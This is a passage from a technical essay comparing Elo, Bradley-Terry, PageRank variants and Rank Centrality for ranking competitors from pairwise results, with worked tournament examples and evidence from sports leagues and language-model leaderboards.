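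Elo ratings, however, depend on the order of the matches. In the 30 matches between P and Q, with equal starting ratings and K at 32, P finishes about 80 points behind Q if P's 20 wins all come first, and about 280 points ahead if Q's ten wins come first. The Bradley-Terry estimate puts P 120 points ahead in both cases. Real results are rarely sorted like this, and a smaller K reduces the effect. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested the effect of order by shuffling 1,000 results between two language models many times and averaging the ratings over the orderings.

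Elo has one guarantee that doesn't depend on fixed strengths. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, as long as ratings don't grow too quickly, a frequent player's average expected score approaches its average actual score, even if an adversary chooses the results. A test on Chatbot Arena data was consistent with this. Bradley-Terry also matches expected wins to actual wins, but with a single set of ratings, while Elo's ratings change during the run. Elo's guarantee therefore applies to predictions averaged over the whole run, and the final ratings can still be in the wrong order, as when P finished behind Q.

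### What the model assumes

Multiplying the probabilities of separate results is correct only if the results are independent, given the strengths. Cattelan points out that independence is doubtful when one person judges several pairs, as each of the Vienna students did. Someone who likes long answers will tend to favour the same language models in every vote. Treating 15 votes from one person like votes from 15 people usually makes the intervals too narrow, and a bootstrap that draws single votes has the same problem. Drawing voters instead, each with all their votes, would avoid it.

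The model also assumes that each competitor has one strength, the same over time and against every opponent. Tennis players improve and decline, so some researchers give old matches less weight. Change over time matters less for language models, which mostly stay the same. But even a fixed competitor can do better against some opponents than its strength implies, and then no set of strengths predicts the results of every pair correctly.

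Finally, the choice of who plays whom must not depend on how the match will turn out, except through results already in the record. Fang and colleagues describe a stricter assumption, common in statistical theory, that the choice of pairs has nothing to do with the strengths. Finding the best-fitting strengths doesn't require this. A Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players with similar scores so far, so strong players tend to meet each other. But the pairing rule uses only earlier results. Given those results, the probability of each pairing is the same whatever the strengths are, so it doesn't affect which strengths fit best. Uncertainty intervals that treat the schedule as fixed in advance may still be somewhat inaccurate.

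A player who accepts matches only on good days breaks the assumption, because the record then contains more wins than the player's usual strength would produce. An organiser who discards results after seeing them also breaks it.

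## What happens when some competitors play more matches than others

Some competitors play more matches than others even when everyone arranges and reports matches honestly. Hamilton and colleagues constructed a three-team tournament that shows how badly this can distort rankings from undamped PageRank (PageRank without random jumps). Teams F, G and H have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so F should beat G in two thirds of their matches and H in four fifths, and G should beat H in two thirds. The results match these proportions exactly, so luck doesn't affect the rankings.

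In the balanced version, each pair plays 15 matches. In the uneven version, F and G still meet 15 times, but H plays each of them 90 times.

| Pair | Record, balanced schedule | Record, uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|
| F against G | 10–5 | 10–5 |
| F against H | 12–3 | 72–18 |
| G against H | 10–5 | 60–30 |

The next table gives the undamped PageRank scores under both schedules, scaled to whole numbers because only their proportions matter.

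| Team | Strength | Losses, balanced | PageRank, balanced | Losses, uneven | PageRank, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 8 | 32 | 23 | 92 |
| G | 2 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| H | 1 | 22 | 22 | 132 | 132 |

Under the balanced schedule, PageRank, Bradley-Terry and a simple count of wins all rank the teams F, G, H. Under the uneven one, PageRank puts H first. With H's score scaled to 1, F scores 0.70 and G scores 0.61. (Hamilton and colleagues report 0.98 and 0.86, which give the same order.) H has not improved and still loses four matches in five to F. The number of wins under the uneven schedule, 82 for F, 65 for G and 48 for H, still gives the right order, so PageRank does worse than the simple count it was supposed to improve on.

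H can come first with fewer than six times as many matches. If it plays F and G k times as often as they play each other, the scores are 20 + 12k for F, 20 + 10k for G and 22k for H. H passes G when k is above 1.67 and F when k is above 2. A twofold imbalance is small compared with the fifteenfold gap in votes between two models on Chatbot Arena in 2023.

Random jumps don't solve the problem. With the usual jump probability of 0.15, H gets 0.425, F gets 0.305 and G gets 0.270. H stays first at every other jump probability except 1, where every step is a jump and all three teams tie.

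Park and Newman's score does restore the order, because it subtracts losses. With their discount α at 0.01, F scores about +112, G +24 and H −136. But extra matches still help a team that wins more than it loses, since a 60–40 record scores higher than 6–4. If F plays each of the others 15 times while G plays H 150 times, at the same win rates as before, G scores about +87 and F +50, although F is twice as strong as G.

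### Strength times losses

In the table of scores, each team's PageRank equals its strength multiplied by its number of losses. Selby proves that this is true whenever the results fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The proof starts from the number of times i beats j, which under an exact fit is

c_ij = m_ij · π_i / (π_i + π_j)

where m_ij is the number of matches between them. Now write s_ij for m_ij / (π_i + π_j). This quantity belongs to the pair, and is the same whichever of the two you name first. The formula becomes

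c_ij = π_i · s_ij

A win matrix that splits up like this, into one factor for the winner and another that the pair shares, is called quasi-symmetric.

Next, give every competitor a score equal to its strength times its losses, π_i · L_i, and see what happens when PageRank passes the scores along. Competitor j hands i the fraction c_ij / L_j of its score:

(c_ij / L_j) · π_j · L_j = c_ij · π_j = π_i · π_j · s_ij

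The losses cancel, and the remaining expression is the same if you swap i and j. Each pair therefore exchanges equal amounts, so every competitor receives exactly as much as it gives away, and the scores don't change from one step to the next. This property defines PageRank scores. If the network is connected, only one set of proportions has it, so these must be the PageRank scores.

Under the uneven schedule, for instance, F passes 18/23 of its 92 points to H, and H passes 72/132 of its 132 points to F, so each passes the other 72 points. Likewise, F and G pass each other 20 points, and G and H pass each other 60.

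You can check whether results are quasi-symmetric without knowing the strengths. If they are, multiplying the wins around a circle of any three competitors gives the same product in both directions. F's wins over G, G's over H and H's over F give 10 × 60 × 18 = 10,800, and the opposite direction gives 5 × 30 × 72 = 10,800. Because of luck, real results rarely pass this test exactly, even when the model is true.

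The amounts exchanged also explain why H came first. Adding them up over all of a competitor's opponents gives its score:

PageRank of i = Σ_j m_ij · π_i · π_j / (π_i + π_j)

Every match between i and j adds the same amount to both scores, however one-sided the contest is. A match between F and H adds 0.80 to each, and one between G and H adds 0.67. H collected 132 points because it played 180 matches, even though it lost nearly three quarters of those matches.

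In a balanced round robin with at least three competitors, the formula gives the right order. The matches between two competitors add equally to both of their scores. Against any third opponent, the stronger of the two gains more, because π_i · π_j / (π_i + π_j) rises with π_i. But the advantage is small, so a moderate difference in the number of matches can outweigh it. F is four times as strong as H, yet under the balanced schedule its score is only 1.45 times as high.

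Undamped PageRank can rank competitors in the wrong order even when they all play the same number of matches, if their opponents differ in strength. A match adds between half and all of the weaker side's strength to a competitor's score, so matches against weak opponents add very little. Suppose X, with strength 2, plays only an opponent of strength 0.25, while Y, with strength 1, plays only an opponent of strength 4. Each of X's matches adds 0.22 to its score, and each of Y's adds 0.80. If they play equally often, PageRank ranks Y above X, even though X is twice as strong. Undamped PageRank can therefore favour competitors with hard schedules, whereas win percentage favours those with easy ones.

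### Dividing by losses

If PageRank is strength times losses, dividing it by losses gives the strength. For the uneven schedule, this gives strengths of 4 (92/23), 2 (80/40) and 1 (132/132). When the results fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this loss-scaled PageRank recovers the strengths from any connected schedule, even if some pairs play more matches than others or never meet. If the model is true but luck affects the results, the ratings approach the true strengths as the number of matches per pair grows.

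The ratings also solve a simple set of equations of their own:

L_i · π_i = Σ_j c_ij · π_j

Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, explain these equations as a system of bets. Each competitor has a fixed stake, which it pays to the winner every time it loses. The stakes are fair if everyone breaks even over the whole record. In the uneven tournament, F collects 2 from G for each of 10 wins and 1 from H for each of 72 wins, a total of 92. It also pays out 92, because it loses 23 times and its stake is 4.

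A competitor's stake is its loss-scaled PageRank, which Slutzki and Volij call its fair-bets score. Its undamped PageRank is the total it pays out, which equals the total it takes in. H has the smallest stake but the largest undamped PageRank because it plays many more matches than the others.

The same rating has also appeared in the study of academic journals, where a citation from one journal to another counts as a win for the journal cited. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed dividing a journal's total influence by the number of references it gives, and called the result its influence weight. This removes the advantage a journal gets from being large. Selby calls it the Scroogefactor, because it rewards journals that give few references.

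With a limited number of matches, loss-scaled PageRank and Bradley-Terry usually give slightly different ratings. Newman notes that random-walk methods like this one come close to the strengths that maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood, but don't match them exactly. Selby compared the precision of the two methods when all competitors are equally strong and play either a round robin or only their two neighbours in a ring. In both cases, the logarithm of loss-scaled PageRank has the same large-sample errors as the Bradley-Terry estimate. The proof does not cover competitors of different strengths.

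### Why the random jump breaks the equality

The proof needs the imaginary fan to move equally often in each direction between every pair of teams. A random walk with this property is called reversible, because it would look the same run backwards. Selby points out that random jumps destroy this property, because they move the fan between teams at a rate that doesn't depend on the results.

Under undamped PageRank, the fan in the uneven tournament spends 43% of the time with H and 30% with F. Adding jumps to a randomly chosen team sends the fan from H to F more often than from F to H, because the fan is with H more often. Moves between F and H then no longer balance, so the scores must change.

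With a jump probability of 0.15, dividing the new scores by losses gives 4.11, 2.10 and 1, which is close to the true strengths. But the error can be much larger. If F and G play each other 300 times and H plays each of them only 15 times, the same calculation gives 1.40 for F, 0.70 for G and 1 for H, so H ranks above G, which is twice as strong. The jump gives every team a score of at least 0.05, however few matches it has played. H has only 22 losses, so dividing by losses turns this small minimum score into a high rating.

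Selby leaves open how large the error can be in general. Loss-scaled PageRank is safest without jumps, but then the fan must be able to get from any competitor to any other in the network.

### Win fractions and Rank Centrality

Replacing win counts with win fractions before running PageRank also reduces the effect of extra matches. F's 72 wins in 90 matches against H then count the same as 12 wins in 15. The two versions of the tournament become identical, and PageRank ranks F first, G second and H third in both.

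Win fractions remove the advantage of playing the same opponents more often, but not the advantage of having more opponents. Under the uneven schedule in the earlier four-competitor example, every pair that meets plays the same number of matches, so using win fractions doesn't change the scores. Z still scores 0.44 and Y 0.20, although Y is four times as strong as Z, because Z has two opponents and Y has one.

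Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, solved this with a small change to the random walk. Ordinary PageRank makes the fan leave a team at every step, however rarely it loses. In Rank Centrality, the probability of moving from j to i is

(i's win fraction against j) / d

where d is the largest number of opponents that any competitor has. With the remaining probability, the fan stays put. The fan therefore spends longer with teams that seldom lose, and because d is the same for everyone, having more opponents brings no advantage.

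In the four-competitor example, d is 2. Z beats Y in 20% of their matches, so a fan of Y moves to Z with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays. Y beats Z in the other 80%, so a fan of Z moves to Y with probability 0.4. If the scores equal the strengths, 1 for Y and 0.25 for Z, the amount passed each way is 0.1. The same balance holds for every pair, so Rank Centrality's scores are proportional to the strengths. Selby and Hamilton et al. both point out that the method is equivalent to loss-scaled PageRank applied to win fractions.

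The divisor d must be the same for every competitor. If you divided by each competitor's own number of opponents, the score would be strength times number of opponents, so competitors with more opponents would still score too high, though by less than before.

Negahban and colleagues tested these methods on simulated results that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulation had 400 competitors, the strongest about ten times as strong as the weakest, and each faced around 60 randomly chosen opponents. As the number of matches per pair rose, the ranking errors of Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry shrank towards zero. The errors of win percentage and of undamped PageRank on win fractions did not, because more matches between the same pairs could not correct for differences in which opponents competitors faced or how many they had. In further simulations, Rank Centrality's ratings were almost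 exactly as accurate as Bradley-Terry's, and both were close to the theoretical limit for unbiased methods.

Rank Centrality's error has a proven upper bound that falls with the square root of the number of matches per pair, but rises in proportion to the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of opponents. An uneven schedule can therefore still make the ratings less precise, even though it no longer biases them.

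International one-day cricket in 2012 is a real example of the correction. The 16 teams played between 15 and 78 matches each. England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but England played 60 against ten opponents and Scotland played 15 against seven. Rank Centrality ranked England third and Scotland 12th. Their true strengths are unknown, but ranking by win percentage alone would have tied them.

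Dividing by the right number removes the systematic advantage of a schedule, but a competitor with a short record can still rank high by luck. This happened when Negahban and colleagues ranked drivers from the 2002 NASCAR stock-car season. They turned each race into pairwise results, counting a driver as beating everyone who finished behind. Rank Centrality then put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second out of 83 drivers, although each had entered only one of the 36 races and finished fourth in it. When the researchers added imaginary wins to both sides of every pair that had met, the two dropped to 11th and 12th.

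### A round robin in which the repaired network disagrees with win totals

The main argument against loss-scaled PageRank is that it can overrate a team even when all teams play the same schedule. In the five-team round robin described earlier, E tied with A for first place under undamped PageRank because E's only win was over A. Dividing by losses only partly corrects this.

| Team | Wins | Losses | Bradley-Terry | Undamped PageRank | Loss-scaled PageRank |
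|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7.57 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 7.57 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bradley-Terry ranks the teams by their number of wins, as it always does in a round robin. Loss-scaled PageRank puts E third, above C, even though C beat E and won twice as many matches. E's only win, over A, earns it A's stake of 3, while C's wins over D and E earn it a total of 1.33.

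E lost to D, and all five teams played one another, so this ranking is hard to defend on the grounds that beating the best team is more impressive than beating D. Hamilton and colleagues take the number of wins as the right standard here, which is the custom in sport and also has a formal basis. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1980 that it follows from a few basic requirements for ranking a round robin.

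The disagreement does not contradict the proof, because these results are not quasi-symmetric. A beat B, B beat E and E beat A, so the product of wins around this cycle is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. The two methods agree on every connected schedule when results fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, loss-scaled PageRank gives extra credit for surprising wins over strong opponents, while Bradley-Terry uses only each competitor's number of wins for a given schedule.

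### What a fair ranking should do

Examples like these show that the methods give different rankings, but not which method to prefer. Another approach is to list requirements that a fair ranking should meet, called axioms, and work out which methods meet them. Slutzki and Volij did this for both undamped and loss-scaled PageRank.

They proved that loss-scaled PageRank is the only rating that meets the following three requirements:

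- If all competitors have the same number of wins and the same number of losses, they get equal ratings.
- If some pairs then play extra matches and split them evenly, the ratings stay equal.
- If one competitor's losses to every opponent are multiplied by a constant, its rating relative to the others is divided by that constant.

The last requirement makes sense if strength represents odds. If a competitor's losses to every opponent double and its wins stay the same, its odds against each of them halve, so its strength should halve too.

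We can follow the proof using the uneven tournament. If we multiply each team's losses by its fair stake, F's losses count four times, G's twice and H's once. F then has 92 losses and 92 wins, because its ten wins over G count double. G has 80 of each and H has 132 of each. The first two requirements imply that teams with as many wins as losses must all get the same rating, even if some have played more than others. By the third requirement, undoing the multiplication makes F's rating four times H's and G's twice H's, and no other ratings are possible.

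Undamped PageRank meets a different set of requirements. It also gives equal scores when everyone has the same wins and losses. But if some pairs then play extra matches and split them evenly, the scores must rise in proportion to the number of wins, which builds in an advantage for playing more. The other requirement is that multiplying one competitor's losses by a constant must leave all the scores unchanged. Moving from the balanced tournament to the uneven one multiplied both H's wins and its losses by six, and PageRank counted only the wins.

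These are reasonable requirements for web pages. Linking to another page doesn't hurt the page that links, and a page shouldn't be able to change the ranking by repeating all its links. Slutzki and Volij therefore recommend undamped PageRank for web pages and loss-scaled PageRank for tournaments. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, similarly distinguish a victory, which is good for one side and bad for the other, from a citation, which need not be bad for the journal that gives it.

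A second proof by Slutzki and Volij uses only two requirements. The first is that when there are just two competitors, the ratio of their ratings must equal the ratio of their wins. Undamped PageRank fails this requirement because a fan who must always leave the loser for the winner alternates between the two and spends half the time with each. The second is that if you remove a competitor and replace its matches with the indirect wins that ran through it, the remaining ratings must keep their proportions.

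If you remove H from the uneven tournament, F's 72 wins over H and H's 30 wins over G give F 72 × 30 / 132, or 16.4, indirect wins over G. Adding F's ten direct wins gives 26.4. The same calculation raises G's wins over F from five to 13.2, so the ratio is still 2 to 1, as it should be.

Bradley-Terry meets the first two of the three requirements for loss-scaled PageRank, but meets the third only when the results fit the model. However, it has two properties that both kinds of PageRank lack.

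| Requirement | Undamped PageRank | Loss-scaled PageRank | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the right order from any connected schedule if results fit Bradley-Terry exactly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal ratings if everyone has as many wins as losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same order as win totals in every balanced round robin | No | No | Yes |
| Reversing every result reverses the ranking | No | No | Yes |

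If you turn every win into a loss, the best competitor should become the worst. *Additive and multiplicative properties of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Csató, 2014) reports that González-Díaz and colleagues considered the failure to meet this condition the major weakness of fair bets. In the five-team round robin, loss-scaled PageRank ranks the teams A, B, E, C, D. If you reverse all the results and turn the new ranking upside down, you get B, C, A, D, E. A drops from first to third because its only loss, to a team that lost to everyone else, now has a large effect. The ranking therefore depends on whether you judge teams by how good their wins are or how bad their losses are, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

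Csató's remedy is to do both calculations and subtract the second set of ratings from the first. This ranks the five teams A, B, C, D, E, which matches the order by win totals but breaks the two ties. When results fit Bradley-Terry exactly, the combined rating still rises with strength whatever the schedule, so the remedy doesn't bring back the original problem.

Undamped PageRank can depart even further from win–loss records. In *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution*, Brandt and Fischer (2007) studied networks in which each arrow shows only which of two competitors came out ahead. They found cases where none of PageRank's top choices had the best difference between wins and losses. However, a competitor that PageRank puts in first place does stay there if it gains another win or turns a loss into a win.

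When competitors have faced different opponents, a ranking method shouldn't have to order two competitors without regard to matches between two others. That requirement sounds fair, and counting wins satisfies it, but the comparison of X with Y in the four-competitor example relied on the matches between W and Z. Csató also judges the requirement unsuitable when opponents differ.

González-Díaz and colleagues compared several methods on a longer list of requirements and placed Bradley-Terry among the best. Their earlier working paper, *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), found that fair bets also did "quite well" but failed some arguably important properties. The result depends on which requirements are included and how much each one matters. Someone who wants a ranking to agree with win totals in a round robin has a clear reason to choose Bradley-Terry, while loss-scaled PageRank may suit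 someone who wants a win over a strong opponent to count for more even when everyone has played the same schedule.

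## Few matches and weakly linked groups of opponents

Loss-scaled PageRank divides by a competitor's losses, so it can't rate a competitor that has never lost. The Bradley-Terry model has the same problem. Suppose U beats V in all three of their matches. The probability of this record is 42% if U is three times as strong as V, 75% if it is ten times as strong, and 97% if it is 100 times as strong. Raising U's strength always makes the record more probable, so no finite strength fits best.

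The same can happen to a whole group. Suppose the teams in two leagues play hundreds of matches inside their own league but only one against the other league, and the first league's team wins it. Multiplying every strength in the first league by ten leaves the win probabilities inside that league unchanged and makes the result between the leagues more probable. The estimated gap between the leagues therefore grows without limit, and the worst team in the first league ranks above the best team in the second because of a single match. If the leagues had never met, the multiplication would not change the probability of the results, and any order between the leagues would fit equally well.

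Both cases violate the condition, which Keener's method also needs, that no group of competitors is unbeaten or winless against the rest. Fang and colleagues credit Lester Ford with proving in 1957 that Bradley-Terry strengths are finite and unique exactly when this condition holds. If a draw counts as half a win for each side, one draw between the two leagues would link them.

Short seasons often fail to meet the condition. In the 2025 regular season of the third division of American men's college lacrosse, Tufts won all 18 of its games and Salisbury won all 19 (Feldman and Bomparola, 2026, *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)*). A plain Bradley-Terry fit would give both teams infinite strength and could not rank one above the other.

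### What a prior assumes

The usual remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which strengths are plausible before anyone has played. The estimate is then the set of strengths that is most probable given both the prior and the results. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judged priors for rating sports teams by four requirements:

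- Swapping two teams makes no difference to the prior.
- Swapping winning and losing makes no difference either.
- The probabilities add up to 1.
- Including another team doesn't change what the prior implies about the rest.

Several well-known priors fail one of these requirements. A flat prior treats every log-strength as equally plausible, so its probabilities can't add up to 1. The most probable strengths under it are the ordinary Bradley-Terry estimates, which can be infinite. The Dirichlet prior, which spreads a fixed total of strength among the teams, fails the second requirement, so reversing every result doesn't exactly reverse the ratings. The Jeffreys prior fails the fourth. It implies a 25% chance that two teams about to play each other twice will win one game each, but adding a third team that plays neither of them lowers this to 22%.

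Whelan found two priors that meet all four requirements. One gives every log-strength the same normal distribution. The other has the same effect as giving every team η wins and η losses against an imaginary opponent of strength 1. Ford's condition then always holds, because every team has both beaten and lost to that opponent.

When there are few results, the estimated odds depend heavily on η. If η is 1, U's three wins over V give U odds of about 6 to 1 in their next match. The odds are 10 to 1 if η is 0.5, and 40 to 1 if it is 0.1. We can't tell from the record which of these is right, because even longer odds would fit it better.

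A prior also reintroduces a small effect of the number of matches. If all of a competitor's opponents are known to have strength 1 and η is 1, its estimated strength is (wins + 1) / (losses + 1). A 3–1 record gives a strength of 2, and a 30–10 record gives 2.8. When two competitors have the same win rate against the same opponents, the one with more matches therefore ranks higher if that rate is above 50% and lower if it is below. This is a reasonable way to treat weak evidence, and the effect fades as both records grow.

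Groups that have never played each other are a more serious problem, because more matches within each group do not remove the error. In the earlier four-competitor example, X played W, W played Z and Z played Y. Suppose W and Z had never played. The table shows each method's results after a very large number of matches within the two remaining pairs.

| Competitor | True strength | Bradley-Terry with either of Whelan's two priors | PageRank with random jumps |
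|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| X | 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Y | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The results show that W is twice as strong as X and that Y is four times as strong as Z. They give no information about how the two pairs compare, so the prior centres each pair on a strength of 1. Y therefore ranks first, although W is actually four times as strong as Y.

### What the random jump assumes

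With its random jump, PageRank also produces scores for any record. If U has beaten V three times without losing, the formula that Radicchi applied to tennis gives U a score of 0.65 and V 0.35. The scores would be the same after one win or 300, because all of V's losses are to U either way. They therefore don't reflect how much evidence there is that U is better. In the Bradley-Terry model with η at 1, by contrast, U's odds of beating V are 2.9 to 1 after one win and 40 to 1 after 30 wins.

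For groups that have never met, the jump amounts to the same assumption as the prior. The imaginary fan can leave an isolated group only by jumping, and jumps land on every competitor equally often. If everyone has lost at least once, each isolated group's total score is therefore proportional to its size, so the average score is the same in every group. In the example, each competitor also has only one opponent to pass its score to, so all four tie.

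Treating unlinked groups as equally good on average is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing else about them, but a poor one for sports leagues, which often differ widely in strength.

### Football leagues that rarely meet

Soccer clubs from different countries rarely play each other. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, rated clubs from 252 leagues in 166 countries using about 1.2 million matches. Glicko is a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Less than 3% of the matches were international, but they are the only data that show how clubs from different countries compare.

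Shelopugin and Sirotkin start each club's rating at the level of its league, which they estimate mainly from international results. They tested the model on seasons from 2021 onwards using log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. In international matches, the model's log loss was 0.555, compared with 0.598 for an Elo system that starts all clubs at the same rating. Removing the league-level start increased the model's log loss in these matches by 0.044, which accounts for its whole advantage over Elo. In domestic matches the increase was only 0.0005, because the level of a league cancels out when two of its clubs meet.

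The estimated levels were accurate where enough international matches existed to check them. Among 142 leagues with at least 20 such matches in the test seasons, clubs' actual results differed from predictions by an average of 0.042 points per match, with a win worth one point. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.040.

Russian clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022. The country's top two divisions are still linked to each other, so the model can compare Russian clubs with one another but not with clubs elsewhere. Shelopugin and Sirotkin therefore leave both divisions out of their published table of leagues. They also omit six leagues that have had no links of any kind to other leagues for three seasons, including the top divisions of Bermuda and Yemen. The software still calculates ratings for all these leagues, but the overall level of the six is still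 their starting value.

For countries with fewer than 30 international matches, the model caps a league's starting rating at 1400, below the average of 1500, on the grounds that such leagues are usually weaker. This is probably more accurate than assuming that all leagues are equal, but it breaks Whelan's first requirement, that the prior should treat all teams alike. He included that requirement because people would consider anything else unfair in a rating system. A club in an isolated league starts with a handicap unrelated to its own results, which is easier to accept when forecasting matches than when deciding which teams qualify for a tournament.

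### PageRank against win percentage when few games have been played

Researchers who test ranking methods on real teams don't know the true order, but in a simulation they can choose it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving PageRank using sports results modeling*, built a simulation and used real seasons from 18 professional leagues in baseball, ice hockey, football and basketball to make it realistic. In their model, the home team i beats the away team j with probability

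1 / (1 + e^−((f_i − f_j + H) / δ))

Here f is a team's strength, H is home advantage and δ sets how random the results are. Without home advantage, this is the Bradley-Terry model with log-strengths of f / δ. In the real leagues, the best-fitting values of f were close to the teams' win percentages, so an H of 0.1 helps the home team about as much as a win rate ten percentage points higher.

The estimates of δ ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. If one team's strength exceeds another's by 0.5, the stronger team wins 98% of the time when δ is 0.13 and 83% when it is 0.31. Relative to the differences between teams, basketball was the least random of the four sports and baseball the most random. Most estimates of H were between 0 and 0.25.

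The main simulation had 30 teams with evenly spaced strengths between 0 and 1. Each team played the same number of games, give or take one, against randomly chosen opponents, and no pair met more than once. The researchers varied the share of all possible pairs that met, and simulated 100 seasons for each setting. They compared each method's ranking with the true order using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A correlation of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the right order.

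PageRank with the usual jump probability of 0.15 beat win percentage only when results were not very random, and it did so over a narrower range of settings as teams played more games. Most of the real seasons had δ values above 0.15, where PageRank was no improvement. In the more random sports, it was clearly worse than win percentage late in the season. Two other measures, based only on how well each method placed the five best teams, gave similar results.

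Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way upsets spread. A surprising result changes the win percentages of only the two teams involved, whereas PageRank passes its effect on to the teams they have lost to, then to the teams those teams have lost to, and so on. Home advantage makes upsets more common, because weaker teams win more often at home. It made all the rankings less accurate, but affected win percentage least. Making the teams closer in strength also reduced the advantage of network methods. The researchers knew the teams' true strengths, so they could identify upsets and delete or reverse some of them. PageRank still didn't overtake win percentage, however many they corrected.

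Their two-directional variant, which subtracts a score for losses from the ordinary score, outperformed win percentage in the less random sports until about 20% of pairs had met, or about six games per team. Early in a season many teams have the same win percentage, and the variant can separate them by whom they beat and whom they lost to.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on real seasons, using the final win percentages as the true order. Averaged over all leagues, the two-directional variant did better only until about 3.5% of the season's games had been played. After that, win percentage did better, but never by more than 0.03 in Kendall's correlation. This test favours win percentage because the final order uses the same measure and includes the early games.

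The simulation provides little evidence about the most uneven schedules. Teams played nearly equal numbers of games, so playing more could do little to raise a team's PageRank score. Opponents were random, so no team spent a season in a weak conference, where ranking by win percentage works worst.

The researchers also didn't fit a Bradley-Terry ranking. When every pair has met once, Bradley-Terry ranks teams in the same order as their number of wins, so at the end of the season it outperforms PageRank just as win percentage does. We don't know how Bradley-Terry and PageRank compare early in the season. A Bradley-Terry fit would need a prior then, because after three games each, about a quarter of the teams would have won all their games or lost them all even if every team were equally strong.

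### Evidence from lacrosse and basketball

American college lacrosse has the sort of schedule that the simulation left out. Its main governing body, the NCAA, rates teams with its Power Index (NPI), which combines a team's win–loss record with the average index of its opponents. A committee sets the weights. Feldman and Bomparola compared the NPI with their own method, Powerwise (PWR), which compares every pair of teams by their head-to-head games, then by their results against common opponents, and finally by a rating based on goals scored and conceded.

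In the women's third division in 2025, Sewanee won all 17 of its regular-season games, but only against weak opponents. The NPI ranked it 11th and PWR ranked it 58th. Sewanee then lost 19–5 in the championship tournament to Washington and Lee, which ranked just one place higher in the NPI. The methods also disagreed about Western Connecticut, which had 16 wins and two losses and ranked 18th in the NPI and 54th under PWR. It lost its tournament game to Rowan 20–5. The two methods agreed much more closely on St. John Fisher, which had 18 wins and no losses and ranked sixth in the NPI and fourth under PWR.

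Seventeen wins over weak teams show that Sewanee was probably better than those teams, but not by how much. A plain Bradley-Terry fit would give Sewanee infinite strength, ranking it level with St. John Fisher and far above every team that had lost and could be reached through the network. A prior would lower Sewanee's ranking, but how far would depend heavily on the size of η. Goal margins put an upper limit on Sewanee's strength, because a very strong team should beat weak opponents by more than Sewanee did.

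The two tournament defeats suggest that the NPI overrated both teams, but they are weak evidence that PWR is better in general. Feldman and Bomparola were promoting their own method, and they describe their cases as illustrations that might seem cherry-picked. PWR also uses goals while the NPI does not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from how each method corrects for the schedule.

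The National Basketball Association (NBA) has a much more even schedule, in which each team plays 82 games and meets every other team two to four times. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Streaks to Synergies* that NBA teams' PageRank scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with their win rates. They then used several regular-season ratings to predict how far each team would go in the playoffs. They measured error as the average number of playoff stages by which a prediction was wrong. They also calculated an F1 score for predicting the champion, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed champions and teams wrongly predicted to win.

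| Rating | Error in playoff stage reached | F1 score for the champion |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| PageRank adjusted for "strength of schedule" | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Win rate | 1.14 | 0.37 |

The adjustment did not improve either prediction. It weights each win by how many of its last ten games the beaten team had won, so it mostly measures recent form. Schedules in such a balanced league also differ little, which leaves little to correct for. Bozhidarova and colleagues trained and tested their predictions on only four seasons, with one champion each, which they caution is too few for firm conclusions. The same caution applies to PageRank's small advantage over win rate in predicting the playoff stage.

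### How many opponents are enough

Statistical theory can be used to predict how accurate a ranking should be if the Bradley-Terry model is true. The simplest results assume a random schedule. For example, *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2016 paper on when random-walk ranking is optimal, assumes that each pair of competitors meets with probability p and that each pair that meets plays L matches. Its aim is to find how large L must be for the probability of misidentifying the K strongest competitors to shrink to zero as the number of competitors grows.

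For n competitors, p must be at least of the order of (log n) / n, which gives each competitor around log n opponents. With fewer, some competitor will probably have no opponents. The requirement is modest, since log n is only about 7 for 1,000 competitors. Fang and colleagues report that Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry, with or without a penalty that works like a prior, both become accurate at about this level. The proofs bound the largest error of any competitor, which matters for ranking because a small average error could still leave one badly misjudged competitor at the top.

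Real schedules are rarely random. According to Feldman, American men's college basketball has 365 teams that play 31 or 32 games each. By the log n rule, a random schedule would need about six opponents per team. But between 45% and 65% of the games are within conferences, so the schedule links the whole division less well than a random one with the same number of opponents per team would.

More matches inside two groups can't make up for a lack of matches between them. Suppose two groups of equal strength have played 20 matches against each other and thousands among themselves. The variance of the estimated gap in log-strength between the groups is then at least 1 / (20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. Even if the estimate is exactly right, its 95% interval still allows either group to be up to 2.4 times as strong as the other. Recent error bounds for uneven schedules depend on the narrowest bottleneck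 in the network as well as on the numbers of opponents, although Fang and colleagues say that no general theory yet covers all such schedules.

### Where the random walk loses accuracy

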